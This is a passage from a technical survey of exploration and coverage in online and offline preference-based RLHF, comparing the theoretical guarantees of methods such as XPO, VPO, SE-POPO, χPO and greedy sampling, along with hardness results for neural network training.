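where E_ref and E_π are averages over responses from the reference model and from π. The first term is zero or negative if π makes the reference responses no more likely than π⋆ does. The other two terms are the error in the predicted reward gap between a response from π and one from the reference model. XPO compares exactly such a pair, which is why it doesn't draw both responses from the current policy. Xie and colleagues state that drawing both from it can lead to too little exploration when β is small. Their guarantee also holds with any other fixed policy in place of the reference model.

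### What the XPO theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with total rewards between 0 and R_max, and makes two assumptions about the policy class. Policy realizability requires Π to contain π⋆. Bounded density ratios require |log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))| to be at most V_max/β for every policy in Π and every trajectory. With a suitable α, after T rounds the returned policy falls short of π⋆ by at most order

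(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C log(|Π|T/δ) / T)

with probability at least 1 − δ, up to further logarithms. Here |Π| is the number of policies and C is the coverability, defined as

C = min over μ of max over π and τ of π(τ)/μ(τ),

where μ can be any distribution over trajectories. C is small if a single distribution gives reasonable probability to everything that any policy in the class is likely to do. In the example with two responses, C is at most 2, since μ can give each response a probability of one half.

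Guarantees for algorithms without deliberate exploration usually depend on the coverage of the reference model, which means setting μ to π_ref. The ratio can then be as large as exp(V_max/β), or about 22,000 for V_max = 1 and β = 0.1. XPO's bound doesn't contain this factor, so the learner can let β shrink as T grows, which turns the theorem into a guarantee for the unregularized reward.

The bound still contains the factor exp(2R_max), and the number of comparisons grows with its square, which is about 500 million for R_max = 5. With V_max also 5, a million policies and C = 2, the bound requires about five trillion comparisons to come within 0.5 of the best policy, ignoring constants and the remaining logarithms.

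The theorem also assumes that step 3 finds the exact minimizer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is not convex in general, even for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features up to normalization. For these policies, the DPO loss is convex in the parameters, but the extra term subtracts α log Z, which is also convex, and this can make the whole loss non-convex. The loss is still convex when β is at least about as large as the reward range. As β shrinks, the loss approaches the standard optimistic objective for a suitable α, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimize.

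As β falls to zero, β log Z approaches the highest reward of any response. Minimizing the loss then means searching for a plausible reward function whose best response has the highest possible reward. In the environment with a choice of sign at every step, that search includes the maximum-cut problem as a special case, so optimism is still computationally difficult with XPO. XPO does turn a constrained search over functions and policies into a differentiable loss, which gradient descent can at least try to minimize. However, the proof requires the loss of each new policy to be essentially no higher than that of π⋆, and a poor local minimum can violate this condition.

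### Two methods from the same month

Two other groups reached almost the same loss in May 2024. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the reward function. Their method, VPO, minimizes the usual fitting loss minus α times the best achievable value, max over π of J(r, π). This fails without a further constraint, because adding a constant to every reward can raise the value indefinitely without changing the fit. They therefore require the rewards to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy. By the same argument as for XPO, the value then equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the calibration policy's responses. If the calibration policy is the reference model, the extra term is the same as XPO's, up to scale.

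The guarantee for VPO is much weaker. For rewards that are linear in d features, with parameter vectors of length at most B, the regret is of order exp(2B + B/β)√(dT), times a factor that depends on how much the calibration policy differs from the reference model. With B = 1, the exponential term is about 160,000 at β = 0.1 and 2 × 10^15 at β = 0.03. The guarantee is therefore least useful when β is small, which is when the policy can move far enough from the reference model for exploration to matter.

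In *Self-Exploring Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) measure the reward of a new response relative to the reference model's responses, which also removes the undetermined constant. Their method, SELM, again has XPO's extra term. They describe the term's gradient as lowering the probability of the policy's own responses with weight π_ref(y)/π(y), so a response that is a quarter as likely under the policy as under the reference model gets a weight of 4. Averaged over the policy's responses, this is the same as lowering the probability of the reference model's responses directly.

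The second version of the SELM paper adds a regret bound of order √T, using Xie and colleagues' proof technique. The bound contains an exponential of the largest |log(π/π_ref)|. For the best policy, this log ratio can be as large as the reward range divided by β, so the dependence on β may be as bad as VPO's. The theorem covers an algorithm closer to XPO than the one Zhang and colleagues ran on language models. In their experiments, they added one new response per prompt to two from an existing dataset, kept the best and worst of the three, and replaced the reference model with the newly trained one after each iteration.

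### Whether these bonuses are optimistic

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that such bonuses can favour responses the reference model already tends to produce. They call a bonus optimistic if it more strongly favours raising the probability of responses that earlier policies produced less often. Their analysis uses the reference model in place of the earlier policies.

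They test the bonus in its original form, the best achievable value, by substituting the reward β log(π/π_ref) into it. Z is then the sum of π(y) over all responses, which is 1, so the value is zero for every policy and the bonus has no effect. With other penalties, the bonus can do harm. If the penalty is the forward KL divergence, the average of log(π_ref/π) over reference responses, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over these responses. This is XPO's extra term with the opposite sign, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

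This argument is correct for the formula it examines, but it depends on how one fixes the undetermined constant in the rewards. The derivation of XPO fixes it by setting the average reward of the reference responses to zero. Li and colleagues consider penalties that average a convex function f(u) over reference responses, where u = π/π_ref and f(1) = 0. With XPO's choice of constant, the value for these penalties is β times the average of (u − 1)f′(u) − f(u). Because f is convex, this is never negative, and it is zero when the policy equals the reference model. The bonus therefore favours moving away from the reference model under all these penalties.

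Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the terms XPO, SELM and VPO actually use are special cases of their own proposal, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). Under the usual KL penalty, GEB lets developers choose any suitable function that decreases as π(y) increases, and average it over reference responses. Choosing −log π(y) gives XPO, while −π(y) and 1/π(y) are new options. Averaging over reference responses avoids having to sample new responses from the policy during training. In practice, they apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparison, so that it doesn't lower the probability of the winners.

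The theorem for GEB gives the direction of the bonus's effect but does not bound regret. The new functions are also badly scaled if π(y) is the probability of a whole response. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^−30, so −π(y) has almost no gradient and 1/π(y) is about 10^30. An implementation presumably needs some rescaling.

### Removing the exponential dependence on the reward range

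In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen and colleagues trace part of the exponential factor to the second response in each pair. If it always comes from a weak reference model, the current policy soon wins nearly every comparison, and its wins reveal little about how to improve it further. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the source of the second response (the "sampler") at intervals. It also changes the bonus from a promised reward to a promised win rate against the sampler:

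average of σ(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))),

with y from the policy and y′ from the sampler.

To see why this helps, suppose every response from a given policy has the same reward, and the sampler's reward is 8 below the best policy's. The best policy then beats the sampler 99.97% of the time. If the learned policy falls five percentage points short of this win rate, its reward is about 2.9 above the sampler's and 5.1 below the best. If each new policy becomes the next sampler and the learner makes the same five-point error each time, the gap to the best policy's reward shrinks to 2.2, then 0.5, then 0.2. Getting within 0.2 using only the original sampler would have required estimating win rates to within 0.007 percentage points.

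The proof uses the fact that when a response's reward exceeds the sampler's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in win probability. With about R_max intervals, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of d · R_max^7 · log(N)/ε² comparisons, where N is the number of reward functions. For R_max = 10, R_max^7 is ten million, while the corresponding factor for XPO, exp(4R_max), is about 2 × 10^17.

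However, the theorem assumes that win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model and are also linear in d known features. Under that model, if rewards are linear in a few features, win probabilities are a logistic function of those features, not a linear one. Chen and colleagues extend the result to a general complexity measure, but that measure could reintroduce the exponential, as the eluder dimension does in the bound for PbOP. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. A smaller β reduces the error from the KL penalty but probably makes the loss harder to minimize, as it does for XPO.

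They ran a simpler algorithm because computing the gradient of the full bonus requires fresh responses from the policy throughout training, which they found too slow. They dropped the part that depends on y, leaving the average of σ(−β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))), and proved that this changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence. The simplified bonus again lowers the likelihood of the sampler's responses. Unlike XPO's term, it levels off, so it has little further effect on a response whose likelihood is already far below the reference model's.

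### A bonus that depends on the data

XPO's term treats all reference responses alike, whether or not earlier comparisons have established how good they are. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bring back an explicit measure of uncertainty. Their method, DEPO, represents each response by 512 numbers computed from the hidden states of a frozen language model. For a pair with feature difference ψ, the uncertainty is proportional to √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where V summarizes the feature differences of past comparisons, as in the ellipsoid from linear bandits. DEPO adds this uncertainty inside the σ of SE-POPO's bonus, which raises the win rate in the bonus more for pairs unlike those already compared.

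If rewards are linear in d features, the exploration part of the regret is of order exp(O(S)) · d√T, where S bounds the length of the true reward vector, so the exponential dependence on the reward scale returns. A second bound replaces d√T with √(dT/γ) + √d/γ², where γ measures how evenly the comparisons cover all directions. Zhang and colleagues present it as an improvement for diverse data. But they assume that feature differences have length at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d. Even at γ = 1/d, the first term equals d√T, so the second bound is never better than the first, apart from constants and logarithms.

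Uncertainty has little effect on training with DEPO's practical loss. Like SE-POPO, DEPO avoids fresh sampling and evaluates the bonus only on past pairs. The uncertainty of a past pair does not depend on the policy, so it can affect training only by changing the slope of σ. With the default settings, a typical uncertainty is 0.02, which changes that slope by at most about 2%. The printed loss also raises the likelihood of the sampler's responses, whereas SE-POPO lowers it, probably because of a misprint in the DEPO loss.

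### Pessimism for a fixed dataset

A learner with a fixed dataset has the opposite problem. If it overestimates a response, no later comparison will correct the mistake. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function in the confidence set:

maximize over π: min over plausible r of J(r, π).

This search is as infeasible as the optimistic one for neural networks. It is easier for linear rewards because the learner subtracts the norm of the feature difference instead of adding it, which makes the maximization a convex problem.

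The benefit of pessimism depends on how well the data cover each policy. If the reference model generated the data, coverage of a policy π can be measured by C(π), the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y from π. Lower values mean better coverage. In the example with A and B, the policy that always gives A has C(π) = 1.01, and the policy that always gives B has C(π) = 100. A pessimistic learner can compete with any well-covered policy, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Guarantees for methods without pessimism, including DPO, depend on the largest C(π) of any policy in the class.

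The simplest relaxation reverses the sign of the optimistic term. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) optimizes the policy against an adversarial reward model, which is chosen to minimize the policy's value plus a fitting loss. The offline version of VPO uses the same idea, and its loss is L_DPO(π) minus αβ times the average of log π(y) over the calibration policy's responses. The extra term now makes these responses more likely, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the method is called DPO+SFT.

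Cen and colleagues show that, for linear rewards, the result is equivalent to pessimism over a confidence set whose size depends on α. Their error bound shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons, but Barla and colleagues point out that the bound still depends on how well the data cover more than just the best policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that DPO+SFT can fail to compete with well-covered policies if the policy class is not convex. The set of language models with a given architecture is not convex. They find the result surprising because XPO, the optimistic counterpart, doesn't need convexity. The difference is likely due to the order of the two optimizations. An optimistic learner maximizes over both rewards and policies, so the order doesn't matter. Pessimism requires a maximum over policies of a minimum over rewards, but DPO+SFT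 computes a minimum over rewards of a maximum over policies. These are generally equivalent only under conditions such as convexity.

Huang and colleagues also argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism by itself. A policy that always gives B has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6, from the reference model, but its chi-squared divergence is 99. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses drawn from the reference model. It equals C(π) − 1, so penalizing it directly discourages policies that the data cover poorly. Their algorithm, χPO, combines both penalties with a one-line change to DPO that replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). If β = 1 and the fitted reward wrongly scores B 5 higher than A, DPO gives B 60% of the time and χPO gives it 4.4% of the time.

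With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, χPO has error of order exp(2R_max)√(C(π) log|Π|/n) against any comparison policy π. According to Barla and colleagues, this choice of β requires knowing C(π), and without that knowledge C(π) moves outside the square root. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences without a reward function, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of one policy. A self-play version of χPO works under a stronger coverage condition.

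χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model generated the dataset, which is often false. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. PEPO, the algorithm of Barla and colleagues, does not need to know where the responses came from. It splits the dataset into L parts and trains a slightly cautious version of DPO on each. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L models assigns it, after correcting for the undetermined constants in their rewards. To sample from this policy, PEPO draws a response from one model and accepts it more often the more the other models agree. Prompts on which the models disagree can take many attempts.

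The theorem for PEPO covers only tabular problems. With X prompts and A responses per prompt, the error is of order √(C(π) exp(R_max) X A²/n). This bound is useless for language models, where A is about 10^470. The theorem also requires the number of models, L, to be about 3.5 log(XA²/δ), which would be more than 7,500 for a language model, though Barla and colleagues found two or three sufficient in practice. They leave open whether, for general classes and data from an unknown source, any DPO-like method can have a guarantee based on the coverage of a single policy.

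## Relying on the starting model instead of added exploration

The simplest learner fits a model to the comparisons so far, computes the best policy for that model under the KL penalty, samples from this policy to get new comparisons, and repeats. It adds no exploration bonus or noise. Because of the penalty, every policy it computes keeps some of the reference model's randomness, so it never entirely stops sampling any response that the reference model can produce. Without the penalty, it might never try a good response that its fitted model wrongly rates as poor.

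Wu and colleagues call this greedy sampling. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, obtains a preference between them, and refits its reward or preference model by maximum likelihood. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the next policy comes from the explicit formula for the best policy, with the fitted reward in place of the true one. Under the general preference model, the next policy is the equilibrium of a game in which each player maximizes its probability of winning the comparison minus a KL penalty. Neither case requires a confidence set. But the equilibrium has no explicit formula, and Wu and colleagues computed it by repeated substitution in tests with only six actions.

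### Why a bounded ratio can replace exploration

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The best policy for a reward function multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and divides by the normalizing constant Z. Both of these numbers lie between 1 and exp(1/β), so

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_r(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

The same limits hold for general preferences if r(y) is replaced by the probability that y beats the equilibrium policy. At β = 1, every candidate for the best policy makes each response between 0.37 and 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does. Samples from the reference model are therefore informative about every candidate.

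The penalty also limits the effect of small reward errors. The identity behind DPO implies that a policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π⋆ by β KL(π̂‖π⋆). The KL divergence between two similar distributions grows with the square of their difference, and an error of e in the reward changes log-probabilities by about e/β, so the shortfall is of order e²/β. After t comparisons the squared error is of order 1/t, so the regret over T rounds grows as log T instead of √T.

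Wu and colleagues prove regret of this order for both preference models, with the eluder dimension d as a factor. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes that factor. Any two candidate policies are within a ratio of exp(2/β) of each other, so a function that predicts well on the responses of earlier policies must also predict fairly well on those of the current one. For Bradley–Terry preferences and N candidate reward functions, the regret is of order

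(1/β) exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

This is the best argument for relying on the starting model, because the bound stays useful even for classes with an enormous eluder dimension.

### Where β enters

Xie and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result. Their Proposition 2.1 covers a case with only two actions and β below about 0.087. For some reference model, there is a constant probability that every policy Online DPO produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds is at least 1/8 below the best. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. They add that the same holds for offline DPO and for a version that collects comparisons in batches.

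In an example with the same numbers, the reference model chooses the better of two actions once in 268,000 draws, and that action's reward is higher by 1/4. The best regularized policy almost always chooses the better action and gains about 1/8 after a penalty of about 1/8. Online DPO draws two actions per round, so after 134,000 rounds there is a 37% chance that none of its 268,000 draws is the better action. Until the better action appears, online DPO only compares the worse action with itself.

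The two results are compatible because β appears in the constant of the greedy bound. Wu and colleagues' main theorems focus on the growth with T, but their appendix gives the full bound for Bradley–Terry preferences:

regret ≤ (4/β) exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ).

The factor 1/β comes from the squared error, and exp(2/β) comes from converting errors under one policy into errors under another.

| β | Largest ratio to the reference model | Constant in the greedy bound | Rounds for which Online DPO can fail |
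|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 | Proposition does not apply |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 5 × 10^10 | Proposition does not apply |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10^21 | 10^46 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | 8 × 10^89 | 134,000 |

At β = 0.01, the regret bound in the greedy theorem is far larger than the regret any learner could accumulate in practice, so a failure lasting 134,000 rounds is consistent with it. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Some exponential dependence on 1/β is clearly necessary for Online DPO, because its regret reaches about 17,000 in the example even though there are only two actions. Greedy sampling should fail on the example too, since neither of its two draws is likely to be the better action. The true exponent could still be much smaller than 2/β.

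*When Greedy Sampling Explores* reports that an optimistic learner avoids the exponential, with regret of order d/β or √(dT), whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, the eluder dimension must exceed about 100 at β = 1, or about seven billion at β = 0.1, for the greedy bound to be better. The paper also reports a small simulation with numerical rewards, three contexts and three actions, in which greedy sampling had lower regret than an optimistic algorithm until the penalty became very weak. Wu and colleagues' tests used β from 1/3 to 1, and at β = 1 greedy sampling did slightly worse than optimism. Standard implementations for language models set β between 0.01 and 0.1, though β matters only relative to the range of rewards.

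The logarithmic regret is also measured against the best regularized policy. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) converts Wu and colleagues' bound into one for the unregularized goal. The conversion requires a small β, but exp(2/β) exceeds T once β falls below 2/log T, or about 0.14 for a million rounds. At that β, the penalty for always giving a response that the reference model produces once in 1,000 draws is about 1, the entire range of rewards.

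### How on-policy data improve coverage

Greedy learners do better than these worst-case constants suggest once they have found some good responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a batched version of Online DPO. The algorithm draws both responses of every pair from the current policy, fits the DPO loss to the new batch, and uses the resulting policy to draw the next batch. The policies are log-linear in known features, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

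Let r be the distance between the current parameters and the true ones. Let C(r) measure how poorly a policy at that distance can cover the target policy's features, with larger values meaning worse coverage. After a batch of n comparisons, the new distance r′ satisfies

r′² ≤ constant × C(r)/n.

A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. For example, if the crude bound C(r) = exp(2r) holds, the distance starts at r = 5, and n is chosen so that the first batch halves it to 2.5, then the second batch reduces it to 0.2 and the third to 0.02. Drawing all three batches from the reference model would leave the distance at about 1.4.

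A learner that samples only from the reference model needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case to come within ε of the true parameters, where R is the initial distance. Batched Online DPO needs only the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε). If C(R) is one million, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, Batched Online DPO needs about 5 million comparisons instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and further logarithms. The constants include a factor exponential in the range of rewards, as in other Bradley–Terry analyses.

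The first batch still needs on the order of C(R) comparisons. Kim and colleagues, citing a proposition by Xie and colleagues, regard this requirement as unavoidable when sampling from the reference model. They also propose a version that avoids it by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature direction. This version needs only two rounds and on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons for d features. But it relies on deliberate exploration, and computing the distribution requires optimizing over all possible responses to every prompt, which is impossible for a language model.

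### How gradient training can lose coverage

Greedy sampling assumes that the learner can compute the best policy for its fitted reward. This is realistic for log-linear policies, because their DPO loss is convex. Developers who train a separate reward model use policy gradients instead, and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy gradients can destroy good coverage.

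REINFORCE, the method underlying PPO, can lower the probability of the best response during training. If each response has its own parameter, REINFORCE changes that parameter in proportion to the response's current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the average. A fairly good response that is already common can therefore gain probability faster than the best response, leaving the best response less likely than before. In one example, the reference model gives the best response at least one time in six. During training, that probability falls to about exp(−c/√ε), for some constant c, and REINFORCE needs exponentially many steps to come within ε of the highest reward. This happens even with exact gradients, and with any strength of KL penalty. Sampling 25 responses from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward would find the best response 99% of the time.

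A fixed penalty does not help because any penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the highest reward is too weak to prevent the collapse. The remedy is to keep a strong penalty but repeatedly reset the reference model to the latest policy. If the learner solves each regularized problem exactly, the policy's reward after t resets falls short of the highest by at most β log(C)/t, where 1/C is the probability that the original model gives the best response. For C = 6 and β = 1, 18 resets bring the shortfall below 0.1. The paper extends the guarantee to simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, two methods widely used for language models.

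Resetting also changes the training target. After t exact steps, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/β), as if the original penalty had been divided by t. Kim and colleagues object that this eventually concentrates all probability on the highest-reward response instead of recovering the regularized target. This matters if developers want the policy to stay near the original model, but not if they use the penalty only to stabilize training.

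Experiments also suggest that policy gradients need better coverage than sampling does. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that produced a target quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it after a plateau of 40 steps. A smaller model never learned to, even though it started at about 0.5%, or one success in every 200 samples. The models also differed in other ways, so the starting probability may not fully explain the difference in learning.

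### Coverage as a limit on computing time

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate the data a learner needs from the computation. Their learner can obtain responses only by sampling them. A weak sampling oracle draws from the reference model, and a strong one draws from any policy in the class. The paper counts how many samples the learner draws and how many of them it submits for a reward. It uses numerical rewards and log-linear policies, but the main algorithm extends readily to comparisons. Coverage enters through

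C = max over x and y of π⋆(y)/π_ref(y),

which is at most exp(R_max/β) for rewards with range R_max. It is roughly how many times the learner must sample from the reference model to get a response as good as π⋆'s.

Coverage is not necessary for data efficiency. For log-linear policies with d features, XPO needs on the order of d²/ε² rewards, however large C is. But Foster and colleagues prove that coverage limits computing time. In the worst case, any algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

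min{C, exp(1/(2β)), exp(β²d/2)}

samples, even with the strong oracle and a single prompt. With β = 0.01 and a million features, the minimum is C or 5 × 10^21, whichever is smaller. The proof hides one good response. The learner can draw about C samples from the reference model until the response appears, or it can search the parameter space for a policy that favours it, which takes time exponential in d.

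Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, depends on coverage only for its computation. It has two phases:

1. Draw many pairs of responses from the reference model, but request rewards only for pairs whose feature difference is unlike those already collected. The number of such pairs has a limit that does not depend on how many samples the learner draws.
2. Repeatedly fit the reward by least squares and sample from the resulting policy, treating the estimated reward gap as zero wherever the first phase left too much uncertainty. The learner does this by drawing from the reference model and accepting a response more often if its estimated reward is higher.

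Setting uncertain gaps to zero keeps the policy's ratio to the reference model at about C for most prompts, so each accepted response takes about C draws. With ten features, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = ε = 0.1, SpannerSampling needs about 10,000 rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on samples is about C × 10^10, or 10^13 for C = 1,000. Even after training, each answer takes about C draws. So although SpannerSampling runs in polynomial time, it is not yet practical.

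### Limits on exploration through the training loss

Good coverage is not enough to make exploration efficient if the learner explores only by changing its training loss. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if it draws every response it submits for a reward directly from some policy in the class. Online DPO, XPO, VPO and SELM are all proper. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic puzzles, no proper algorithm can achieve both a number of rewards polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε and a running time polynomial in d, exp(1/β) and 1/ε. SpannerSampling achieves both, so the restriction on how the learner explores causes the limitation.

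In the proof, each response corresponds to a clause of a logical formula, and the hidden reward parameters correspond to an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Almost every policy in the class nearly always gives one uninformative response. The exceptions are policies whose parameters satisfy many clauses, so finding a useful policy requires approximately maximizing the number of satisfied clauses. This settles a question Xie and colleagues had left open by showing that, in the worst case, no algorithm can minimize the XPO loss efficiently, even for log-linear policies. The theorem does not cover a learner that samples many responses and chooses which to submit, as SpannerSampling does.

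Exploring within a response can reduce the computation much further. If the best policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the reference model does, a response of 100 tokens can be 2^100, or about 10^30, times as likely. The running time of a second algorithm by Foster and colleagues depends on the ratio for individual tokens instead of whole responses. It works backwards from the last token and resumes from partial responses. But it assumes that the best policy is log-linear at every token, which does not follow from linear rewards, and its polynomial bounds are much worse than SpannerSampling's. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that what the policy can reach by ordinary sampling limits learners that cannot resume from partial responses, but not all learners.

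The low data requirement also depends on the reward having a simple structure. For rewards that judge only the final outcome, *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the starting model.

Methods for exploring beyond the reference model can therefore more plausibly reduce the need for human judgments than for computation. If C is a million, a developer can generate a million responses and have people compare only the informative pairs. If C is 10^30 and only the best response earns a higher reward, adding an exploration bonus to the loss will not find it. Exploration is more feasible when partial improvements also earn higher rewards. A learner could then cover a ratio of 10^30 in ten stages, each making good responses 1,000 times as likely.

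## Whether a gradient-trained network can be the assumed oracle

The guarantees for general function classes all leave some training problem to an oracle. In practice, developers would use gradient descent on a neural network instead, so the guarantees apply only if the network does what the proof assumes. The algorithms discussed so far make four different assumptions:

| Assumption | Algorithms that need it |
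|---|---|
| Lowest loss on a fixed set of comparisons | GINOP, REGIME, PR-LSVI, RPO, greedy sampling |
| Low regret on any data sequence | MinMaxDB, AURORA |
| Lowest value of a non-convex optimistic loss | XPO, VPO, SELM, SE-POPO |
| Exact posterior sample | PbTS, PSPL, FGTS.CDB |

Fitting a fixed dataset is the weakest of these. An online regression oracle can do it approximately. If the learner feeds the oracle comparisons drawn at random from the dataset for long enough, the loss of its average prediction comes close to the lowest in the class.

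The reverse is not true. Suppose a class has a million functions, function i predicts 1 on input i and 0 on every other input, and every outcome is 0. A learner that always uses a best-fitting function may pick function 1 for input 1, function 2 for input 2, and so on, because each fits all the earlier data perfectly. After 999,999 inputs, its total squared error is 999,999. A learner that averages the predictions of all the functions that still fit the data has a total squared error below 0.65 on the same inputs.

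Ordinary fitting is a special case of minimizing an optimistic loss, since setting α to zero removes the extra term. The general problem can be much harder, as Foster and colleagues' hardness theorem for the XPO loss shows.

Exact posterior sampling is the strongest assumption. For a finite class of N functions, a sampler that accepts any prior and any dataset can do the other three oracles' jobs. If it receives many copies of every comparison, its draws concentrate on the best fit. If the prior also strongly favours high-value functions, they concentrate on the minimizer of the optimistic loss instead. The average prediction of many draws also has low regret, because its total log loss exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most log N on any sequence.

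GINOP and PbOP, which use optimism as a benchmark, must also search a confidence set, so a perfect fit alone would not make them practical.

### Hardness in the worst case

For small networks, even the weakest assumption fails in the worst case unless P = NP. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports Blum and Rivest's result that training is NP-complete for a network with one output and two hidden step-function units. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even when each input is two numbers and the task is only to decide whether the network can fit the data perfectly.

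Their proof encodes a logic puzzle in the data. Four hidden units can produce a "levee", a strip of the plane where the function equals 1, with zeros further out on both sides. The data points force each levee to run in one of a few directions, and each direction represents one choice in the puzzle. Because the target error is zero, the theorem also rules out approximating the lowest error within any constant factor. The best exact algorithm they cite takes on the order of 2^k n^(dk) operations for k hidden units and n points in d dimensions, or about 10^43 operations for ten units and 100 points in the plane.

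This theorem applies only when the network has fewer hidden units than data points, since a wider network can fit any consistent dataset. Even when a learner can fit its data, predicting new outcomes can be hard, whatever its architecture. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, study the case where the true function is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the inputs are Gaussian, and the labels contain a little Gaussian noise. In this setting, a polynomial-time algorithm that predicted even slightly better than a constant would yield a fast quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest vector in a lattice, a problem cryptographers believe is hard.

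The hard functions in their proof are waves that rise and fall many times along one hidden direction. Finding that direction is hard, although a learner that knows it can easily see the pattern. The result should also hold for comparisons because, as argued earlier, a learner who sees rewards can simulate the judge.

This may not matter much for human preferences, which presumably vary more smoothly than these waves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that an earlier cryptographic result shows that expressive networks can encode hard problems when nothing is assumed about the data, not that practical networks are unlearnable. However, learning can remain hard even when the data is assumed to have some structure. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) proves this for some inputs that lie on a manifold, a curved surface that may have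 far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

### Data that change with the learner

A more practical objection is that the learner's own choices determine its data. Saha and Krishnamurthy need an oracle that predicts well on any such data, whereas a network is usually judged by its accuracy on new examples from its training distribution.

In the online training loop that Li and colleagues describe in their paper on exploratory bonuses, each policy update moves the data towards responses that the reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. The reward model then has to predict comparisons between responses that were rare in its earlier data.

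The reward model must also keep learning. If 200,000 comparisons arrive in batches of 64, retraining from scratch after every batch would require processing about 313 million comparisons, even with a single pass each time. Continuing from the current weights, known as a warm start, takes far less computation but can make the network worse at prediction.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it. A ResNet trained this way with the Adam optimizer reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.0% when trained on all the data from the start. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. Networks trained either way fitted the training data equally well, so the difference did not show in the training loss. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, was hardly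 affected.

When images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap grew as more data came in. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed it, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch. A faster remedy was to shrink all the weights towards zero and add a little noise before each new round of training. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the two-stage test and found that penalties on the weights usually closed the gap in small models but gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger network. Resetting or rescaling weights worked better.

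Both studies used image classifiers, whereas a reward model usually starts from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text. Ash and Adams note that their findings are consistent with the known benefits of such pretraining. But the two halves of their data came from the same distribution, so the damage occurred even without the distribution shift that a preference learner causes.

### Why large networks may do better

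Extra size can make training easier. Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026), in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, give an algorithm that finds the exact best fit in polynomial time for any ReLU network of constant size in which each hidden unit feeds into at most one other unit. They also show how to convert any other network of constant size into one with the same depth but more units that meets this condition and can represent at least the same functions. The running time grows very quickly with the number of units, so the result is of theoretical interest only.

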